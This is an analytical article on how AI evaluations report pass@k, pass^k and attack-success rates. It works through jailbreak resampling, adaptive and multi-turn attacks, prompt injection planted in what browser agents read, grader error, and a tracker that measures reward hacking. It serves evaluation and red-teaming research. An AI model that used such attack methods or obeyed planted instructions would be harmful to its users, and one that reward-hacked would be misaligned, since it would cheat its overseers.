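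Both rates must also come from the same settings. The best temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, depends on k. For one small model in the Codex study, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature helps pass@100 because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. So an evaluator who tunes the temperature for a high pass@100 may get a lower first-attempt rate than the model could reach.

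### When every attempt has to succeed

A customer-service agent that handles a refund correctly in one of three attempts is of little use. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests such agents, therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, again averaged over tasks. For a single task, it is $p^k$, where $p$ is the probability that one attempt succeeds.

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are the same, and then they move apart. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts at rebooking a flight. Its pass@3 is about 97% and its pass^3 is 34%. How far the two measures diverge over a whole set of tasks depends on how the successes are distributed:

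| k | pass@k, 70% chance on every task | pass^k, 70% chance on every task | Both measures, if the model always solves 70% of tasks and never the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.8% | 70% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, reports a pass^1 of 22.2% and a pass^3 of 8.9% for an agent built on GPT-4o. If the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^3 would have been 22.2% cubed, or 1.1%. The actual figure was about eight times as high because the agent solved some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever. An average success rate is therefore not enough to calculate either pass^k or pass@k.

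The unbiased estimate of pass^k is the fraction of k-attempt groups that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For 7 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, it gives 29%, while the plug-in formula $(c/n)^k$ gives 34%. Milletarì and Kundu show that the plug-in estimate is too high on average for pass^k, whereas it is too low for pass@k. El Filali and Bedar present the plug-in formula as the definition of pass^k. With few attempts per task, their formula makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

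Authors sometimes confuse pass@k with pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, cites GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks of τ-bench as 61% at pass@1 and 25% at "pass@8". The 25% is a pass^8. It can't be a pass@8, because a model's chance of succeeding at least once can't fall when it gets more attempts. If a reported pass@k is lower than the pass@1 for the same model, tasks and settings, the label is probably wrong.

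In *τ-bench*, all attempts at a task start from the same customer request and the same database, so a pass^8 of 25% is the agent's chance of succeeding eight times in a row on one randomly chosen task. Eight customers usually bring eight different requests. If these are random draws from tasks of the same kind, and the agent succeeds on 61% of single attempts, its chance of serving all eight customers is 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The rate for repeats of one task is higher because a task the agent has succeeded at once is probably one of the easier ones for it.

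### Choosing between the measures

Pass@k is suitable when correct answers are easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score a model would get if an oracle that knows the unit tests picked its best attempt. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from retrying depended on being able to check the answers.

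Failed attempts must also use few resources and do little damage. A programmer can quickly delete 99 faulty functions, but an agent that works for hours on each attempt uses a lot of time and computing power, and one that deletes the wrong database can't simply try again.

Attackers can often recognise a success and discard their failures. Someone trying to break into a server, for example, knows when an exploit has worked and can discard those that haven't, as long as the failures don't raise an alarm. In a test of this kind of dangerous capability, pass@k with a large k therefore reflects the threat more closely than pass@1. The argument is weaker for a laboratory protocol, where a mistake may show up only after weeks of work and use up scarce materials.

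For an agent that acts without supervision, the first attempt matters because nobody is there to choose among several. Pass@1 is enough when a company only needs to know how many failures to expect. If its agent processes 1,000 refunds with a 99% success rate, the company should expect about ten errors and can budget for them. If a single failure would ruin the whole job, the company needs the probability that the agent makes no mistakes. That probability is pass^k for k repeats of the same task, and pass@1 to the power k for k different tasks. At 99% per task, an agent completes 100 different tasks without an error only 37% of the time.

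The choice of k can change a conclusion about progress. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks such as booking and banking support. Training raised the average success rate in all five areas by 4 to 15 percentage points. At pass@5 the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally. A safety evaluator who looked only at pass@20 would conclude that little had changed, although the model had become noticeably better at working unsupervised.

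### Unit tests counted as attempts

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that makes the pass@k estimator meaningless. A coding task often has several unit tests, and the code must pass all of them to count as a solution. The error is to set n to the number of unit tests and c to the number passed, when n should be the number of complete attempts and c the number of successful ones.

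Suppose an agent makes a single attempt and its code passes 4 of 10 tests. The attempt has failed, but if we count each test as an attempt, with n = 10, c = 4 and k = 5, the pass@k formula gives 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. If the code passes 2 of 5 tests, the formula gives 1.000, because any group of five tests must include a pass. The code passed 40% of the tests in both cases, and the scores differ only because one task has more tests. Used this way, the formula measures the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that the code passes, which isn't useful to know. Unit tests run on the same code are also far from independent attempts.

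Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents on ten tasks, with eight attempts at each. The faulty calculation gave the agents scores of 0.96 to 0.98, and the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.12. It is unclear how common the error is. They attribute it to "current implementations", but the faulty code they examine is from their own framework, CodeBench, and the inflated scores come from synthetic data.

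They also ran a small test on real software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made one attempt at each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public software projects. Its code passed an average of 80% of the tests for each task, but it solved only one of the five tasks. On one of the other four, the code passed all 644 tests of features that already worked and failed both tests of the bug it was supposed to fix. The gap between the 80% average and the single solved task comes from partial credit, not pass@k. With partial credit, code that doesn't fix the bug can still get a nearly perfect score.

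Jiang and colleagues give their corrected measure a misleading name, "reliability@k". They say it should reflect whether a single deliberate attempt succeeds, but it still uses the pass@k formula, so the score rises with every retry allowed. In a test with real models, one agent had a reliability@5 of 0.793, and by the bounds above, its first-attempt success rate could have been as low as 27%.

### How recent reports state k

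The robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both a per-attempt rate and an all-attempts rate. The prompt injection score is an average per query, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks. For jailbreak attempts by attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI plots the defender's success against the number of attacks, and the model succeeds only if it resists every one. This is pass^k from the defender's side, which equals 1 minus the attacker's pass@k. The two scores come from different tests, but they would not be directly comparable even on the same test. A defence that holds 99.79% of the time per attempt would withstand 100 independent attempts with a probability between 81% and 99.79%, depending on whether its failures are spread evenly or confined to a few weak spots.

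OpenAI states its criterion in words, so a careful reader can tell the two scores apart. The article by noze lists only first-attempt results for SRE-Bench in its comparison table and gives the results within four attempts in the text. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, gives both kinds of rate for a set of ten long hacking scenarios. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. If every scenario has equal weight, it succeeded in only about 66% of its attempts at those nine. To interpret the nine-of-ten result, a reader also needs the number of attempts per scenario, because that number is the k in pass@k.

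Mixing different values of k in one column can hide a large difference between models. In the 2021 study, the open model GPT-J solved 11.6% of the HumanEval problems at pass@1 and 27.7% at pass@100, while Codex solved 28.8% at pass@1. Listing GPT-J's pass@100 score beside Codex's pass@1 score would make the two models look about equal, although Codex solved about two and a half times as many problems on the first attempt.

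## What does an attack-success rate count, and when can two be compared?

In the spring of 2025, nearly 2,000 people spent a month trying to make AI agents break their own rules. The security company Gray Swan organised the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute hosted it. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, the participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. The same article gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must come from weighting or grouping the attempts differently. It also reports that every agent failed at least once in every category of forbidden behaviour, and one could count that as a 100% success rate.

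A report could call any of these numbers the attack-success rate (ASR). As with pass@1 and pass@k, it matters whether the rate is based on one try or many, but here the attacker makes the attempts and the developer hopes they fail.

### How evaluators build the rate

Evaluators begin with a set of attack goals, such as getting a model to explain how to set up a phishing website. They fix what the attacker knows about the model, which attacks are allowed, and whether the developer's filters are active. They also choose a grader and the number of attempts at each goal. If they allow several attempts, they need a rule for combining the results into one verdict per goal. A common rule counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, which makes the attack-success rate the attacker's pass@k.

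Chouldechova and colleagues find the name "attack-success rate" (ASR) misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, whereas the rates in the jailbreak studies they examined are shares of goals. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the ASR as the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. The two definitions are equivalent only if there is exactly one attempt per goal.

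Anthropic reported both kinds of rate in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, models controlled a computer while an automated attacker planted hostile instructions in what they read, refining its attacks as it went. Against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, single attempts succeeded 14.2% of the time without additional safeguards and 9.1% with them. Taken at face value, the safeguards had the opposite effect over 200 attempts, where the attacker succeeded in 85.7% of cases without them and 92.9% with them.

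Chance may also explain the difference. Every 200-attempt rate in that test is a multiple of one fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 goals. The attacker would then have reached 12 of them in one condition and 13 in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The single-attempt rates average over many more attempts, but at the same few goals, so they are less precise than they look.

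The denominator can also differ between models. When Anthropic tested Claude as a browser agent, it divided the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and so encounter different numbers of attacks. The resulting rate measures how often an attack succeeds once a model has read it. It leaves out any protection a model gets from never reaching the planted page, whether the model used good judgement to avoid the page or failed to find it.

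An attack-success rate also depends on how success is defined. In a later competition, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 3.2%. If an agent forwarded private data to the attacker but mentioned this in its reply, the attack counted as a failure, even though the attacker had received the data. Without the concealment rule, the rate would have been the same or higher.

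### The best of 392 responses against a single one

Chouldechova and colleagues use a published comparison of two jailbreak methods to show how much the combining rule can matter. Huang and colleagues had compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Meta's open model Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported an ASR of 89% for the new method and 31% for the old one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

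Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request as it is and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues collected eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the grader judged it. For the older method, which refines an attack over 500 steps, they collected only one response to the final attack, and the grader judged that.

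If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. An attacker who simply repeated the request 392 times would therefore achieve nearly every goal for which one response in a hundred succeeds. The 89% figure estimates how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% figure estimates how often a single response does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the older method is also scored on its best result from 392 of its 500 intermediate attacks. The published figures are not enough to tell whether the new method would still have the higher success rate.

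They then checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. For each of 100 harmful requests, they drew 49 responses at each of the 49 settings from two sizes of Llama 2. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% at almost every setting and changed only when the randomness was very high, but the ASR for the best of 49 responses rose as the randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others. These changes roughly cancelled in the average. With 49 tries, however, even a 5% chance per response becomes a 92% chance of at least one success, so the small increases affected the best-of-49 ASR far more than the decreases did.

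Any new jailbreak should beat a simple baseline, the success rate of unaltered requests sent the same number of times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each scored on its best of about 50 attempts, with unaltered requests sent once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time, while the best jailbreak reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered 50 times each, with high randomness, and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. The two teams used different graders, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Even so, much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the repeated attempts.

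### Requests that break no policy

Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of harmful requests the first time it was asked, which seems alarmingly high for one of the safest models in the comparison. Another model complied with 52%, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. These high rates led Chouldechova and colleagues to read the requests.

Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories that the usage policies of large AI companies restrict. The adult-content requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps and one for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering either would not violate the policies on any reasonable reading. In the political-activities category, jailbreaks had attack-success rates (ASRs) above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Chu and colleagues presented as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues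 judged that complying would be a clear violation for one of the ten requests in that category, borderline for seven and clearly permitted for two. A model that answered all ten would have an ASR of 100%, though only one answer would be a clear violation.

The 83% resampling result uses the same 160 requests, so it has the same weakness. It is good evidence that resampling raises an ASR, but it doesn't reliably show how often Llama 2 gives dangerous help.

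Mislabelled requests also distort comparisons between models. A model that refuses to explain how subscriptions work gets a lower ASR than one that answers, so it appears safer when it is only less helpful. Readers can notice this if the report also gives the refusal rate on permitted requests.

### When some goals are harder than others

Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in the 2025 competition that had worked on several models, and measured how often an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate reached 92% for some rivals.

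If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of achieving its goal, independent of the other attempts, ten attempts at each goal would achieve 38% of the goals (1 − 0.953¹⁰), and a hundred would achieve 99%.

| Attempts | Reported ASR | Same 4.7% chance for every goal | 7.5% chance for 63% of goals, none for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

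The shortfall is small after ten attempts and very large after a hundred. Of the goals not achieved in the first ten attempts, only 44% were achieved in the next ninety, whereas with equal odds 99% would have been. Most of the easy goals had already been achieved, leaving mostly hard ones. A goal can be hard because of the goal itself or because of the attacks available for it. If all the attacks collected for a goal are variants of one trick, they will tend to fail together.

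The last column shows a simple mix that would produce almost the same series, with 63% of the goals somewhat vulnerable and 37% impossible to achieve. Its two parameters are fitted to the results for 1 and 100 attempts, so only the middle row tests it, and there it is off by half a percentage point.

The fit doesn't prove that 37% of the goals are impossible, because a very difficult goal could also produce a hundred failed attempts.

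### "Ten times as likely", at fifteen attempts

By the time Claude Opus 5 was released, Anthropic's models had scored so well on this benchmark for several releases that it no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic switched to a newer benchmark, also from Gray Swan, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks hidden in material an agent reads. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Anthropic writes that Sol was "10 times as likely to be successfully attacked".

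The card also reports one-attempt results of 3.1% and 0.2%, a ratio of about 15. Because 0.2% is rounded, the exact ratio could be anywhere from 12 to 21. The table extends the comparison beyond 15 attempts with invented figures, which assume that every attempt on a given model has the same chance of success, chosen to reproduce that model's result at 15 attempts.

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Ratio | Difference |
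|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reported) | 3.1% | 0.2% | about 15 | 2.9 points |
| 15 (reported) | 20.0% | 2.0% | 10 | 18 points |
| 100 (hypothetical) | 77% | 13% | 6 | 65 points |
| 1,000 (hypothetical) | almost 100% | 74% | 1.4 | 26 points |

No rate can exceed 100%, so as attempts increase, the weaker model's rate eventually levels off while the stronger model's keeps rising, and the ratio between them shrinks. The real curves would differ from the hypothetical ones because some goals are harder to achieve than others. If attackers could only ever exploit Opus 5 in a few scenarios, its rate would level off early, and the ratio might even rise again. The "ten times" figure applies to 15 attempts and can't be carried over to another number. The ranking is more robust than the ratio, because Opus 5 did better at both numbers of attempts, and Sol's rate after one attempt was higher than Opus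 5's after 15.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts the defence's failures or its successes. Opus 5 held out against 15 attempts 98% of the time and Sol 80% of the time, so Sol was about 10 times as likely to fail, while Opus 5 was about 1.2 times as likely to hold out. Both ratios are correct, but a reader who has the two percentages doesn't need either ratio.

A rate of 2.0% over 28 scenarios is a weak basis for a ratio. If the scenarios count equally, the rate would be 2.0% even if attacks succeeded 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. With a different set of scenarios, the rate for Opus 5 could easily have been half or twice as high, which would have made the ratio 20 or 5 instead of 10.

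In this test, Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but reached the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. If they do, the test was harder on Claude, and the gap between the models without safeguards is larger than the results show. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because the attacks came from a contest in which participants had attacked that model. Attacks that succeeded against Gemini in the contest are more likely to work on it again.

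The single-attempt ASRs in the two Anthropic cards, 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 0.2% for Opus 5, come from different benchmarks, so they don't establish a 23-fold improvement in eight months. The newer benchmark builds on the competition with the concealment rule, in which attacks on Opus 4.5 itself succeeded only 0.5% of the time, about a ninth of its rate on the older benchmark. The competition counted every attempt by every participant, whereas the older benchmark kept only attacks that had already proved effective. The card for Opus 5 offers a sounder comparison with Opus 4.8 on the same 1,130 attacks, in which the ASR within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

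### What an imperfect grader adds

So far the grader has been assumed to be right. Suppose that a share α of all responses are real successes for the attacker. The grader recognises some of them, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share that it recognises. It also counts some failed attacks as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it gets wrong in this way. The real successes contribute TPR·α to the reported rate, and the failures contribute FPR·(1−α). With one attempt per goal, the expected result is

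$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If the true attack-success rate (ASR) is 1%, 10,000 responses contain 100 real successes and 9,900 failures. A grader with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% will find 90 of the successes and wrongly flag 198 of the failures. The measured ASR is then 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the counted successes are false.

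When few attacks succeed, a grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the ASR is correct. This grader judges 97.9% of the responses correctly, but one that called every attack a failure would be right 99% of the time. The false-positive rate matters most here because it applies to the failed attacks, which make up nearly all the responses.

If the error rates are known, solving the equation for α removes the bias:

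$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Here the corrected rate is (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works less well when the true rate is low, because small errors in the FPR then change the result a lot. If the FPR were really 2.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.4% instead of 1%. At an FPR of 3%, it would be negative. The FPR is itself an estimate. If people check 200 failed attacks and find that the grader flagged four of them, the FPR is 2%, with a Wilson interval from 0.8% to 5%. To estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points, they would have to check about 19,000 failures.

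When successes are this rare, it takes less work to have people check every response that the grader flagged. In the example, they would read 288 responses and find 90 real successes. The resulting rate, 0.9%, leaves out only the ten successes that the grader did not flag, and a reader can allow for these if the report states the TPR.

False positives inflate an attack-success rate much more when each goal gets repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, the grader has a false-positive rate of 2%, and a goal counts as achieved if the grader flags any of 50 responses. If the grader's errors are independent, the measured success rate will be about 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. In practice, the figure would usually be lower because a grader tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses. Still, the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained from 50 tries with very random output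 calls for caution, because that part of their argument assumes a perfect grader.

Anthropic says the grading model in its browser test misses almost no successful attacks but produces some false alarms, and calls the resulting estimate of robustness conservative. That is fair for a single model, whose true ASR is probably lower than reported. But false alarms also hide differences between models. If a grader caught every success and counted 2% of failed attacks as successes, true ASRs of 1% and 0.1% would appear as 3.0% and 2.1%, so a tenfold difference would look about 1.4-fold.

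### Graders that treat models differently

If a grader's error rates are the same for all models, the measured gap between models shrinks, but if they differ between models, the grader can create a gap where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true ASR of 50% and the grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. On model A, the grader flags 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures. On model B, it flags 90% and 30%. The expected ASR is therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, and a reader would conclude that A is safer.

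Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both their rule-based grader and their grading model often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe responses as compliance, because the model had an unusual way of responding safely. These errors were rare with other models. Error rates can also differ between jailbreak methods. Some methods use text that makes no sense to a human reader, and a model that fails to interpret it may give an answer that looks helpful but isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want reports to state the grader's error rates separately for each model and each method, which few do.

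Erez and colleagues measured the effect of changing the grader. They used Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports an ASR for each. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 categories of attack, and had two graders judge the same responses. One was Garak's own, which usually looks for fixed phrases or patterns. The other was a language model with general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

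The graders disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in one. Graders tossing coins would disagree about half the time, so in that last category they must have applied nearly opposite criteria.

Disagreements about single responses can cancel out in the overall rate, but Erez and colleagues found that the reported scores could still vary by up to ±33% with the choice of grader. To reduce this problem, they used a third language model as a referee, which worked through a series of checks without seeing the other graders' verdicts. They replaced Garak's graders where this improved agreement with the referee, and accuracy rose from 72% to 89%. The referee is itself a model, but they compared its verdicts with human labels and found it reliable. A grader that is wrong about one response in nine may be accurate enough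 to distinguish an ASR of 20% from one of 80%, but it can't support claims about the rates of 1% or 2% that developers now report for their best models.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

An observed difference between two ASRs is evidence that one model resists attack better than another only under certain conditions:

- The goals are the same for both, and achieving them would do harm or break a stated policy.
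- The attacker has the same knowledge, tools and attacks in both cases, and nobody chose the attacks for having beaten one of the two models.
- Additional safeguards are active for both or for neither, unless the claim is about finished products.
- The number of attempts per goal and the rule for combining them are the same.
- The grader's errors are small compared with the rates, and about equal for both models.
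- There are enough goals to make chance an unlikely explanation of the difference.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, meets several of these conditions better than a collection of system cards could. One organisation writes the tests, runs them on each new model and publishes all the results, so a reader can expect the goals, the number of attempts and the grader to be the same for every model within one benchmark. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

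The percentages mean different things on different benchmarks. The tracker's figures for chemical and biological misuse are the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. The figure for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task, is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and no attacker is involved. For prompt injection, the tracker uses 15 attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that these are 15 different attacks. This is a harder test than repeating one attack 15 times, because a model that has resisted an attack once will often resist it again.

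The page for Google's Gemini 4 Neon lists 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking. The first two use the same measure, so they can be compared. The third uses a different one, so it doesn't show that Neon is more inclined to cheat than to help with a chemical weapon. The chemical figure covers only an attacker who tries once. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a chemical misuse rate of 1.4%, about a quarter of Neon's, but as with Sol and Opus 5, that ratio need not hold for someone who keeps trying. According to iAfrica, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, the tracker's own results show that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

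iAfrica reports prompt-injection success rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The gap between Nemotron and the two Google models is too large to be plausibly explained by grader error or chance. But it may partly reflect filters, since people can run an open model on their own machines without any, while a company that offers a closed model may screen its inputs and outputs. This is the right comparison for a business choosing what to install, but for a researcher who wants to know which model was better trained to resist attacks, it is fair only if the closed models had no extra protection.

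The order of the two Google models is less certain. If every goal gave one yes-or-no result, evaluators would need about 92,000 goals for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2.3% and 2.5%. Pairing the results by goal would reduce that number, but probably not to the size of an ordinary benchmark. Grader errors also matter at rates this low. With 15 attempts per goal and independent errors, an FPR of only 0.15% per response would produce an ASR of 2.2% against a model that resisted every attack. Ranking the models at the top of the table therefore requires intervals and the grader's error rates for each of them, though the contrast with Nemotron would hold without either.

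The 2.0% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's card also can't simply be added to the tracker's table, where it would rank first, ahead of Argon. The attacks and the treatment of safeguards may have changed between July and December, even though both tests come from Gray Swan and both figures refer to 15 attempts. The tracker takes its attacks from competitions, so its results also depend on which models the competitors were attacking. A model that came out later never faced attackers who were working on its particular weaknesses.

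Testers can also report what a successful attack would cost, instead of a success rate for a fixed number of attempts. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of them reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across requests) below an estimated $14,000, so that figure is only a lower limit. With a cost, readers don't have to choose between 1, 15 and 100 attempts, but the estimate depends on what the testers assume about prices and the attacker's skill.

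## What does an attack-success rate say about real attackers?

An attack-success rate can measure how often attacks on a model succeed or how often a model succeeds at attacking something else. Anthropic reports the first kind when it says that 0.2% of single prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. The AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Mythos Preview completed a network attack in 3 of 10 attempts is the second kind. A low rate is reassuring in both cases, but it means the model has a strong defence when the model is the target, and that it is a weak attacker when it carries out the attack. The card for Opus 5 contains both kinds of result, so readers have to check which kind a percentage is.

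Evaluators choose the attacks used to test a model's defences, so the attack-success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how skilled or determined real attackers are, or how many there are. Anyone using an ASR to support real-world claims needs to know how the test attacks compare with real ones.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The simplest test sends the same fixed set of attacks to every model. It is inexpensive to run and easy to repeat. But the attacks have usually worked against older models, and developers may have trained newer models to resist them. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can try something else. An adaptive attacker in a test does the same, using the model's responses to choose the next attempt.

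A multi-turn attack runs over several messages in one conversation, but it is adaptive only if the later messages depend on the model's replies. FAR.AI, for example, sent some models prewritten follow-up messages and counted these attacks as static.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence reached more than 90% against most of the defences. Two of the defences help a model keep to the user's request when it reads planted text, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request. A standard set of fixed attacks had an ASR as low as 1% against these two. When a language model repeatedly rewrote the attacks in an automated search, the ASR rose above 95% for both.

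The 95% success rate doesn't predict how often criminals will succeed, either. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how hard it would be. Real attackers may do better than the fixed set of attacks and worse than the search, but we can't tell from either number where they fall.

Tests also differ in what the attacker adapts to. In its coding test, Anthropic ran an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had practised on earlier models, against Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios. With extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 was among the models the attacker had practised on, part of the gap comes from that practice, and an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 would probably succeed more often.

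### Single messages and conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a role or escalate gradually. Attack-success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single-turn attacks and from 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks.

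| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

A buyer who looked only at single-prompt results would prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Nova 2 Lite. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack-success rate of all 15 models and Gemini 3 Pro had the second highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost equal rates on single prompts, but in conversations attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5.

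Success rates for the three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 percentage points from the single-prompt test to the multi-turn test. Extra tries at the same goals can't lower the share that an attacker achieves, so the tests must differ in more than the number of turns. The single prompts cover content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn attacks fall under headings such as murder, bomb threats and extracting the model's instructions. Cisco also counted successful attacks, of which there were almost five per conversation, rather than conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

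These differences affect the other models too, so GPT-5.4's rise from 2.7% to 24.7% may come partly from persistence and partly from different goals. The study is good evidence that a ranking on one test doesn't carry over to the other, but it doesn't isolate the effect of longer conversations. With only about 97 conversations per model, chance could easily explain the differences among the Claude models, most of which had rates between 11% and 14%, but not a gap like the one between 8% and 88%.

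Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that models need extra protection. It tested the models without the filters that companies often put around them, and it chose many of the single prompts because they tend to succeed. Conley and Chang disclose both choices and warn that their rates don't estimate real-world prevalence. But in an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use". Attackers surely persist after a refusal, but the study collected no data on what they do, so her claim needs other evidence.

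### No success in 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios with hidden instructions written by professional red-teamers (people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses). The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario. With a protection called auto mode switched on, no attempt succeeded. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article says that the result holds only with auto mode.

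Auto mode uses one filter to look for planted instructions in what the model reads and another to block dangerous actions. Without any safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and 15 without it, and against Mythos 5 in 71. With auto mode, they succeeded in none against either model, and the number for Opus 4.8 with extended thinking fell from 81 to one. The zero is therefore mostly due to auto mode, and a user who switches it off doesn't get the same protection. Anthropic's desktop agent always runs at least the first filter, but the card gives no browser result for that filter alone.

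By the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with an attacker succeeding within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the bound to 0.23%, but ten attempts at one scenario have too much in common to be treated that way. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) counts an adaptive attacker's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the earlier ones.

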